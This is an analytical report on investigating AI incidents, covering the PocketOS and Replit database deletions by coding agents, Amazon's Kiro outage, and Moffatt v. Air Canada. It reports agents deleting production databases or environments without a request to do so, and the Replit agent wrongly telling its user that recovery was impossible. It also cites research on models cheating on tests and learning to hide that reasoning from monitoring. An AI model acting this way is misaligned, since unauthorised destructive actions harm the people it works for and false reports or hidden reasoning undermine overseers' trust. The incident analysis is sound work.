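The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is further from the facts. Its machine-written summary mentions neither Railway nor the recovery, so a reader would conclude that the data were gone for good. It also gives a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible, and by then his customers were already working on the old copy. The entry files the event under real estate, perhaps because a model took "rental" to mean property. The OECD is still right to classify the event as an incident, since car rental firms spent a Saturday without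 records of who was coming to collect a car. But the entry overstates the severity, and nothing on the page would alert a researcher to that.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess and wrote that it had guessed, assuming that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the volume was shared across environments or read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and headlines repeated it. The reply does not support PC Gamer's conclusion that the agent knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway, because an agent that guessed wrongly about the volume did not know what it was about to delete.

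The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* was more careful and warned that some of the details came from the chatbot itself. The caution is justified because a language model writes each reply from the text it is given. When Crane asked his question, that text probably included the instructions, the command and the result, and the model interpreted this log much as an outsider would. The question also came from a user who had just lost his data, so an apologetic list of broken rules was a likely reply whether or not those rules played any part in the deletion. A different model, given the same log and asked why the first one had acted as it did, might well have produced a similar explanation.

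Some sentences in the confession are therefore better evidence than others. Anyone with the log could check the statement "You never asked me to delete anything." They could also check the agent's statement that it had not read the documentation, since opening a page would have left a trace. The statement that the agent guessed is harder to check because it concerns what led to the command. The best evidence for it would be reasoning that the model wrote before it sent the request, and Crane did not publish any.

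Even reasoning that a model writes before it acts can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' step-by-step reasoning does not always reflect what produced their answers. Ezell and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of OpenAI models that cheated on tests. The models often wrote down the plan to cheat before they carried it out, so the reasoning was useful evidence. But when the researchers trained models with strong penalties for such thoughts, the models could learn to hide the behaviour. An explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model has already seen the outcome.

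Commenters on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, disagreed about how far to trust a model's explanation of its own actions. One objected that people also invent reasons for what they did, as experiments on patients with severed connections between the halves of the brain showed, and that models do sometimes correctly identify which part of their instructions prompted their behavior. Another cited Anthropic's experiments on introspection as a reason to think that models have some access to their own earlier processing. These arguments are reasons to treat a confession as a lead, but they don't show that this one was accurate.

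A third commenter suggested testing this by rebuilding the situation in a fake environment and checking whether removing the stated cause changes what the agent does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cursor replays the session 500 times and the agent deletes the volume in 25 runs. If the agent acted on the belief that it was touching only staging, adding a note to the files that the volume holds production data should prevent most of the deletions. A drop to 2 would support the confession, but if the count stayed at 24, the belief probably had little to do with the deletions.

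Two details show why this kind of check matters. The rule, as the agent quoted it, forbids destructive commands in *git*, the software that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent broke that rule only if one reads it broadly. LatestLY also reported that the agent had deleted a storage volume shared by staging and production. In its confession, the agent said only that it had not checked whether they shared one, and Abdelwahab simply calls it a production volume. The difference matters for prevention, because a token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion if the environments had separate volumes, but might have made no difference if they shared one.

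### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, an agent had made a false statement after deleting a database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform, and posting about it on X. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

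Lemkin also asked whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, would not work, but he tried one and it worked. The agent had correctly reported the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones automatically, make restoring easier, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. He also promised a postmortem. His posts confirmed the failure, but they did not include the agent's log, so they did not show why the agent ignored the freeze.

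Lemkin and Crane both at first reported a permanent loss, and both were wrong. Lemkin relied on what the agent told him, and Crane relied on Railway's documentation and a dashboard in which the backups looked unavailable. Customers tend to post when things look worst and report any recovery later, often in a separate post with fewer readers. A catalogue that records severity from the first post will overstate it.

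### PocketOS in the framework of Ezell and colleagues

Ezell and colleagues link each of their three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) to the logs that could be used to test for it. They use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

The table applies these categories to PocketOS, using only public sources. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.

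| Factor | What public sources establish | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
| Training data and learning methods | *Empty* | Anthropic's documentation and change logs; access to the same model version |
| System prompt | The agent quoted a rule on git commands, and Crane says it is consistent with Cursor's published prompt and his own project rules | The full instructions sent in that session |
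| Scaffolding | Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and none stopped this one. *Why is unknown* | Cursor's logs of its filters, and the mode the agent was in |
| **Contextual** | | |
| Task definition | "A routine task" in staging, according to Crane | Crane's prompts |
| Tools | The request, the token's full access and the immediate deletion, on which Crane and Railway agree | Railway's record of which environments used the volume |
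| Information | A credential mismatch and a token in an unrelated file, according to Crane | The error message and the files the agent read |
| **Cognitive** | | |
| Observation | *Empty* | Tool results, to see whether anything marked the volume as production |
| Understanding | The agent's later statement that it assumed only staging was affected | Reasoning written before the request |
| Decision-making | The agent chose to delete without a request to do so, according to Crane. *Which alternatives it considered is unknown* | The same reasoning, and the earlier steps in the log |
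| Action execution | The request did what it was written to do, so the error came earlier | Nothing further for this step |

The tools row is the fullest because Railway had its own records and published what it found. An important fact missing from the scaffolding row is whether the agent was in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves. According to a comment on Hacker News, Crane later posted that it was. If so, a restriction that should have blocked the request failed, and Cursor would have to explain whether the software enforces plan mode or merely instructs the model to follow it. Crane's long post mentions that a Cursor team member had acknowledged a "critical bug" in plan mode after another incident in December 2025, but it does not mention that PocketOS's agent was using the mode. Some commenters doubted that it was.

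The system prompt row is also hard to place because Crane's post does not separate Cursor's system prompt from his own project rules. Ezell and colleagues define the system prompt as the developer's text, which here would be Cursor's, while the project rules came from the customer. If the instruction never to guess was in Crane's rules, it would be up to PocketOS to change it, but if it was Cursor's, every Cursor user might have been working under it.

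No single company could complete the table, because Cursor would have the scaffolding logs, Anthropic the training records, and Railway the state of the volume. The transcript would be the most useful document, since it is relevant to six of the ten rows, and Crane may have been able to export much of it. But it could contain credentials and customer data, and he had already contacted lawyers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs in such cases.

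Some of the gaps make the failure harder to explain but matter less for preventing another. Railway did not need to know why the agent sent the request in order to make API deletions reversible. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the course provider DataTalks.Club, lost his production database in March 2026 when a Claude Code agent deleted it. Chandler notes that Grigorev added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent. Crane asked for confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself. Several Hacker News commenters replied that an agent would answer an ordinary confirmation prompt, and that limits on what a token can do are safer.

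An investigator would need the logs to tell whether another model or a clearer instruction would have prevented the deletion, and the logs may not last. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If that applied to the requests Cursor sent for PocketOS, Anthropic's copy would have expired around May 24, 2026, unless someone had arranged to keep it.

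## The Kiro outage at Amazon: a cloud provider with no outside postmortem

In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, uses it internally and sells it by subscription. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. PocketOS's founder could tell the public about his lost database because he was the customer, but no customer is known to have described the Kiro outage. It became widely known only in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon has an internal account of the outage but has not released it.

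### What the newspaper's sources and Amazon say

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. According to the sources, engineers let Kiro make changes in mid-December, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and those engineers did not need the second person's approval that the company normally requires. Amazon employees also described another incident in recent months, involving a different coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

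Amazon replied on its corporate website that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, unless the user configures it otherwise.

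Amazon's rebuttal disputes less than its tone suggests. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that Amazon had told the Financial Times it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so the company accepts that an AI tool was involved. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration of its own. It also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

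In its most forceful denial, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper had already reported Amazon's position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is over which part of the company the incident happened in, so reading "entirely false" as a denial that it happened at all would lead to an undercount of incidents.

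| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service affected | A customer-facing system | Cost Explorer, in one mainland China region | The two accounts are compatible |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" | Monitoring data for the service |
| AI involvement | Kiro made the changes | AI tools were involved, by coincidence | Both accept some involvement |
| The decision to delete | Kiro's | Not addressed in the rebuttal | Kiro's transcript |
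| Approval | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks its user by default | Kiro's settings and the approval log |
| Permissions | The same as the engineer's | Broader than expected | The role's configuration on that day |
| Second incident | A production outage involving Amazon Q Developer | Outside AWS | Amazon's internal account of it |

Probably only Amazon has the evidence in the last column. Outsiders could have checked only the extent of the outage, and even that is unclear. Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects to Amazon's figure of one region in 39. AWS runs its mainland China regions as a separate partition, and Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer went down across the whole partition. If Quinn is right, every AWS customer in mainland China lost the tool.

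### How "user error" and "agent error" can both be true

If both accounts are broadly accurate, the Cost Explorer outage probably required at least four things: a role with too many permissions, an agent that inherited them, no second person checking the change, and a decision to delete. Amazon's explanation focuses on the role, while a headline from The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7105* (2026), focuses on the decision: "Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake". Ezell and colleagues would call the role a contextual factor and the decision a cognitive error, and would expect an investigation to cover both.

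The broad role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it tried to. Deleting and rebuilding a system is an ordinary repair in a test environment, where nobody depends on the old copy, and an agent that did not recognise it was working on a live service might well do the same there. Quinn writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds systems from templates, but gives no source for that detail.

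Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is very likely true, but an agent could still make the mistake more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers with the overly broad role delete a live system in 2 of 10,000 repairs done by hand, while agents with the same role do so in 20 of 10,000. The misconfigured role would have contributed to all 22 deletions, and each could have happened by hand, but using an agent would still have made a deletion ten times as likely.

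Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures to support this. It may have some of the data for a comparison, since Engadget reports that managers set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and closely track adoption. A fair comparison would also need the number of changes that people and agents each made to live systems, and how often each group's changes went wrong.

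Kiro's default setting raises another question. If Kiro normally asks before it acts, then one of three things happened:

- The engineer saw the proposed deletion and approved it.
- Someone had configured Kiro to act without asking.
- Kiro should have asked and did not.

The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" fits the second possibility best, but it does not rule out the others. "User error" would reasonably describe a careless approval or setting, but a missing request for approval would be a defect in a product that Amazon sells, and Kiro's customers would want to know about it.

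Amazon's remedy does not show which of the three it was. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live production systems, but The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The Decoder argues that adding such safeguards afterwards fits poorly with blaming the user. The safeguards are weak evidence against user error, because companies often add a second reviewer after purely human mistakes too.

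Both sides have reasons to prefer their own version. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to AWS customers, so a story about AI-caused outages is especially unwelcome to the company. The four sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how close they were to the event or whether they had a grievance. Whether the outage is called an AI error or a user error matters less for responsibility than it would have in the PocketOS case, because Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service. In the PocketOS case, Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and the customer could each blame another party.

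### The document Amazon wrote and the one it did not publish

Amazon says it reviews operational failures through a process called Correction of Error, regardless of their effect on customers, and that it did so here. AWS recommends the same method to its customers, advising them to write an account that covers the impact, a timeline, a chain of "why" questions leading to the underlying causes, and actions to prevent a repeat. A document like this would probably fill much of the last column in the table above. According to The Decoder, the internal postmortem described the event as an outage of AWS cost management features. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never shared the postmortem publicly.

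For larger failures AWS publishes what it calls a Post-Event Summary. AWS promises one when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and also meets one of these conditions:

- A significant percentage of control plane API calls fail. These are the requests with which customers create, change and delete their cloud resources.
- The issue affects a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure, resources or APIs.
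- The cause is a total power failure or a significant network failure.

Cost Explorer may well have met the second condition, since the tool seems to have been unavailable across the region. But for most customers, half a day without a spending report is an inconvenience, and AWS decides what counts as broad and significant. AWS has published 18 summaries for events between April 2011 and October 2025, but none for December 2025.

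The most recent one, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, covers an outage in Northern Virginia that began at 11:48 p.m. on October 19, 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. It gives outsiders times to the minute, divides the outage into three periods of customer impact, and names the components that failed in each. The outage lasted 14 and a half hours, slightly longer than the 13 hours reported for Cost Explorer. It also disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Fortnite, according to Engadget.

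A threshold based on customer impact makes sense for customers, who mostly want to know why their own products stopped working, but it is poorly suited to studying agents. How an agent came to delete part of a live system is worth knowing even when few people notice, because the same agent could have the same kind of role on a more important service. Outside pressure can also influence whether AWS publishes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Handling a Regional Outage*, which compares how AWS, Microsoft and Google responded to regional failures in 2023, reports that the article itself contributed to AWS publishing an account.

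### How the databases recorded it

An incident must pass six filters to reach a public database. The Kiro outage passed the first three inside Amazon, where people noticed it, connected it with an AI tool and wrote it down. It did not pass the next filter, disclosure, until employees spoke to a reporter about two months later. If an engineer had typed the same deletion by hand, the Financial Times would probably not have been interested, and outsiders might never have heard of the outage.

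The incident's listing on the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page is careful. Its title includes "reportedly implicated", and the listing places the outage in one mainland China region and includes Amazon's denial. The editors created the ID on April 5, 2026, about six weeks after the press coverage, and they mark the December 15 date as approximate in the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026). The description misleadingly calls Kiro an internal tool, although Amazon sells it. It is also slightly surprising that the database includes the outage, since its scope rules normally leave out service outages with no documented serious consequence.

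The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is less reliable. Its machine-written summary reports "at least two outages" at AWS but omits Amazon's denial of the second. It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. The entry classifies the event as harm to critical infrastructure because many businesses depend on cloud computing. However, the outage affected a cost report, which few businesses depend on in the way they depend on the servers and databases that kept running.

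### The retail outages of March 2026

Three weeks after its first rebuttal, Amazon published a second, this time about failures on its shopping website and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes the Financial Times report that started the dispute. Amazon had met on March 10 for a "deep dive" into recent outages, and an internal briefing referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", in which "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for e-commerce services, wanted senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff.

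Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly one and that the outages were unrelated events within a single week. It said that only one involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and said that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first assertions. Amazon's post does not list the corrections.

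Someone deleted the reference to AI from the meeting document before the meeting took place, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. Fortune (2026) attributes the report of a deletion to CNBC, which had also seen internal documents. The deletion is suspicious, but it may have been an ordinary correction if the first draft blamed AI before anyone had finished investigating. Who removed the phrase, and why, is not public.

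The deleted phrase and Amazon's rebuttal also cover different periods. Roytburg writes that the document traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI covers a single week of outages. Both could be accurate, and a researcher would need internal accounts of every incident since the summer to know whether the first draft was right.

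Business Insider obtained figures for two of the outages, which NDTV repeats:

| | March 2 | March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Delivery times at checkout were wrong | Shoppers could not check out or see prices |
| Lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Reported cause | Triggered in part by the AI tool Q | A change to the live system that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process |

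On these figures, the outage with a reported AI connection accounts for about 2% of the lost orders. Headlines that attributed Amazon's bad week to AI were therefore misleading, although the public documents do not rule out that someone used an AI tool to prepare the change of March 5. Treadwell's response also went beyond AI. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both this requirement and Amazon's denial that it had new approval rules for work with AI. The two are compatible if the reset applied to all code changes, whether written by people or AI.

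Amazon's statement that the cause of the single AI-related outage was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by its own account the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon argues that its systems should have contained the mistake, but that is a second cause alongside the first. The event would still be a doubtful entry in a catalogue of agent failures, because a person read the advice and made the change. It is also unclear whether Amazon called the tool an agent. Roytburg quotes Amazon's post as blaming advice that "an agent" inferred from the wiki, whereas a copy of the post has "an AI tool". Either Amazon edited its text or Roytburg misquoted it.

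### Why outsiders rarely investigate cloud providers

Aviation investigators can take a plane's flight recorder. The equivalent in the Kiro case would be the agent's transcript, the role's configuration and the service's logs, which are all on Amazon's own systems. Customers see only that a page does not load, so they may not be able to tell whether the cause was a software fault or a deleted environment, or whether an agent was involved.

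AWS customers' contracts do not give them much more information. The service agreements typically offer a bill credit when a covered service falls below a promised level of availability, but they do not give customers the logs. Independent auditors examine AWS, but their reports assess whether security controls worked over a period, and customers receive them under confidentiality terms. Employees who know what happened usually owe their employer confidentiality, which helps explain why all four of the newspaper's sources were anonymous. A provider's lawyers may also advise against publishing a frank account that customers could use in a lawsuit. Railway did publish one after the PocketOS deletion, but by then a customer had told millions of people about it.

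No public body has a general power to investigate cloud outages. Two investigations from other fields show what such a body can add.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector experts within the Department of Homeland Security. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The hackers had forged credentials with a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

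The review also corrected Microsoft's own postmortem. In September 2023 the company had written that the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft later concluded that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not amend the postmortem until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. How the hackers got the key remained unknown.

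The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the board's, while the board was examining Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies. Because the board's subject was cybersecurity, it would have been unlikely to review an outage caused by an engineer's own tool.

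France has an investigator with a narrower remit, BEA-RI, which covers industrial accidents. The government set it up after a fire at a chemical plant in Rouen in 2019. In 2022 it published a report on a fire that had destroyed one of the cloud company OVHcloud's data centres in Strasbourg in March 2021. Its investigators could examine the burnt building and its electrical equipment, but they could not establish the initial cause with certainty. The bureau could investigate because a data centre is also an industrial site, with batteries and generators that can burn. If software had erased the same servers, the customers would have lost the same data, but the bureau would have had no reason to investigate.

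### Whether any law required a public account

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents or risks, but none required Amazon to publish an account of the Kiro outage. To do so, a law had to be in force in December 2025, cover Amazon and this kind of tool, set a threshold that the outage reached, and require publication. No law met all four conditions.

| Rule | When it applies | Threshold | The Kiro outage |
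|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | From August 2026 in the original timetable | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Too early, outside the EU, and too minor |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Too minor |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | Too early and too minor |
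| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027 | Similar to California's | Too early and too minor |
| US securities law | Already in force | Importance to a reasonable investor | Too small for Amazon |

The EU's AI Act would probably not require a report on an outage like this one. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cost Explorer was restored, and nothing in either account suggests that customers lost anything except access to their cost reports. A coding assistant also would not ordinarily count as a high-risk system. The nearest category covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and Kiro was changing a billing tool. Article 73 directs reports to authorities in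 the member state where the incident occurred, and this one occurred in China. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems to as late as 2028.

Article 55 was already in force, but it applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. It would matter only if Kiro used one of those models, and it has the same threshold for a serious incident.

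California's law took effect about two weeks after the outage. It covers developers of frontier models, and the incidents it lists include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also lists loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. An agent that deletes a live system against its operator's wishes without hurting anyone would not qualify as a loss of control, however large the financial loss. Mengesha and colleagues describe New York's law as similarly narrow and found that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Neither the EU's rules nor the two state laws require reports to be published, so even a far worse outage might have produced a report that outsiders could not read.

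Securities law is the exception, because its reports are public. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. AWS's revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was $35.6 billion, according to GeekWire. Even if all of AWS had earned nothing for 13 hours, it would have lost about $210 million, or 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. The outage affected one reporting tool in one region, which is a tiny fraction of AWS, so the loss could not plausibly matter to Amazon's shareholders unless they took the outage as a sign of wider problems with Kiro.

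*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well securities filings cover AI incidents in general. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models assigned each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings, to one of 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk at either time.

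| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The half with some disclosure overstates how much investors learn about actual failures. A match means only that a filing mentioned the same type of risk, often in a general sentence about the company's use of AI. A warning that AI systems may make errors would match an outage like Kiro's without revealing that one had happened. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Meta, which added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

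Disclosure also depends on who bears the harm. In their filings, companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The Kiro outage is a system failure, the type of incident that companies disclose best. Amazon, however, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, or 5%, against 45% across all companies. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is rarely material to a company of Amazon's size, particularly when AI is not its main business.

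Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents in a public database, most of which had reached it through the press. Their sample could not include outages that stayed inside a company, and companies were unlikely to disclose in filings what they kept out of the news. The share of all AI incidents that companies report to investors is therefore probably below 1.7%. The comparison also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not SEC registrants, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

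## Moffatt v. Air Canada: what a court ruling establishes

A company that tells investors little about an AI failure may have to say more when a customer sues. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is one of the best-known rulings on a mistake by a company's AI system. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. The dispute was over 880 Canadian dollars. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

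### The wrong answer and the airline's defence

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after the trip.

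Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and later a ticket back, and applied for the discount on November 17. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the reply. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that terms in its tariff (the conditions attached to its tickets) protected it, but it did not submit those terms. It also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".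 Retellings often attribute Rivers's wording to the airline.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, a legal wrong with five elements:

| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers relied on |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The relationship between a business and its customer |
| The chatbot's reply was untrue or misleading | The screenshot and the airline's own bereavement page |
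| Air Canada had not taken reasonable care | The contradiction, and no explanation of why customers should check one page against another |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the reply | Moffatt's account, which fitted the prompt application and the later emails |
| Moffatt lost money as a result | The ticket prices and a reduced fare of about $380 each way, which Moffatt said the airline had quoted by telephone |

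Air Canada knew its fares but submitted no evidence of them, so Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the $380 figure. The total award was $812.02, consisting of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

Rivers made two addition errors in calculating the damages. Rivers lists the two tickets at $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but uses a total of $1,630.36. The parts of the reduced outbound fare add up to $464.23, but Rivers uses $474.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88, $20 more than Moffatt received.

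### What the tribunal did not find out

Nothing in the table depends on how the chatbot worked. Rivers wrote that it makes no difference whether information comes from "a static page or a chatbot", because a company is responsible for its whole website. Technical evidence could have mattered most to the question of reasonable care. If Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly, it would have had a better defence, but it offered nothing of the kind. The ruling therefore leaves open most of what someone studying AI failures would ask:

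- *What kind of system the chatbot was.* Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about this, so Rivers fell back on a general description of chatbots. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply may have been a stored text that an employee had written.
- *Why it gave the wrong answer.* Someone may have misread the policy when writing the text, the policy may have changed, or a language model may have made the answer up.
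- *How often it did so.* A stored text would have misled everyone who asked the same question. A generated one might have misled only Moffatt.
- *Whether the airline corrected it.* The representative's email mentions an update, but Rivers does not say whether one followed.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with "pre-programmed automated tools". This seems to assume that Air Canada's chatbot was more advanced than those tools, which may be right, but the ruling doesn't establish it.

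Moffatt v. Air Canada did not involve an AI agent. The chatbot answered a question and used no tools, and Moffatt bought the tickets. Catalogues of agent failures often list the case anyway, perhaps because it is one of the few with a judgment, or because the airline's defence used the word "agents" in its legal sense of people who act on another's behalf. The case would not get the agent label under the AI Incident Database's rules.

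### Allegations, findings and holdings

Court documents contain several kinds of statement, and a catalogue that treats them alike will record claims as facts.

| Kind of statement | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | One party, which still has to prove it | A browser kept sending data after users switched the setting off |
| Finding of fact | The judge, after weighing the evidence | Moffatt relied on the chatbot's reply |
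| Holding | The judge, as the legal conclusion that decides the case | Air Canada is liable for its chatbot's misleading reply |

The allegation in the table comes from a lawsuit filed on November 27, 2026 against Perplexity, an AI search company that also makes the Comet web browser. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Comet sent the company the full address of each page people visited after they had disabled access to their browsing history. The plaintiffs ask for $5,000 per violation under California's privacy law. No court has ruled on the case, and no independent technical investigation has confirmed the claim, so the lawsuit is evidence only that two people made the accusation.

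A finding of fact is stronger, but it depends on the rules and evidence of that case. Moffatt had to show only that each element of the claim was more likely true than not, and nobody questioned either side in person. A small claims tribunal's holding can influence later cases, but other courts do not have to follow it.

### Where disputes drop out

The bicycle parts wholesaler might want the vendor of its invoice agent to cover the duplicate payments that its suppliers cannot return. Most disputes of this kind end before a judge issues a written decision.

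The wholesaler may never make a claim, because a lawyer could cost more than the missing money. Moffatt's claim was easier to bring because the tribunal charged $125 and did not require a lawyer. The software contract may contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker whose rulings the parties usually keep confidential.

If the case reaches a court, the vendor can still offer a settlement. Air Canada told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, and Moffatt denied accepting it. A customer who took the coupon and gave up would have left no public record.

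Evidence can also stay out of public view when a case continues. The vendor may have to give the wholesaler the agent's transcript but get a court order keeping it confidential, and a judge may seal exhibits that contain trade secrets. The judgment may not explain the failure either. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, a judge could apply the cap without asking why the agent mistook reminders for invoices.

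The case against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to characters that a language model plays, shows what remains on the public record when a lawsuit is settled. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the app's chatbots had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her lawsuit and others by several families, without disclosing the terms.

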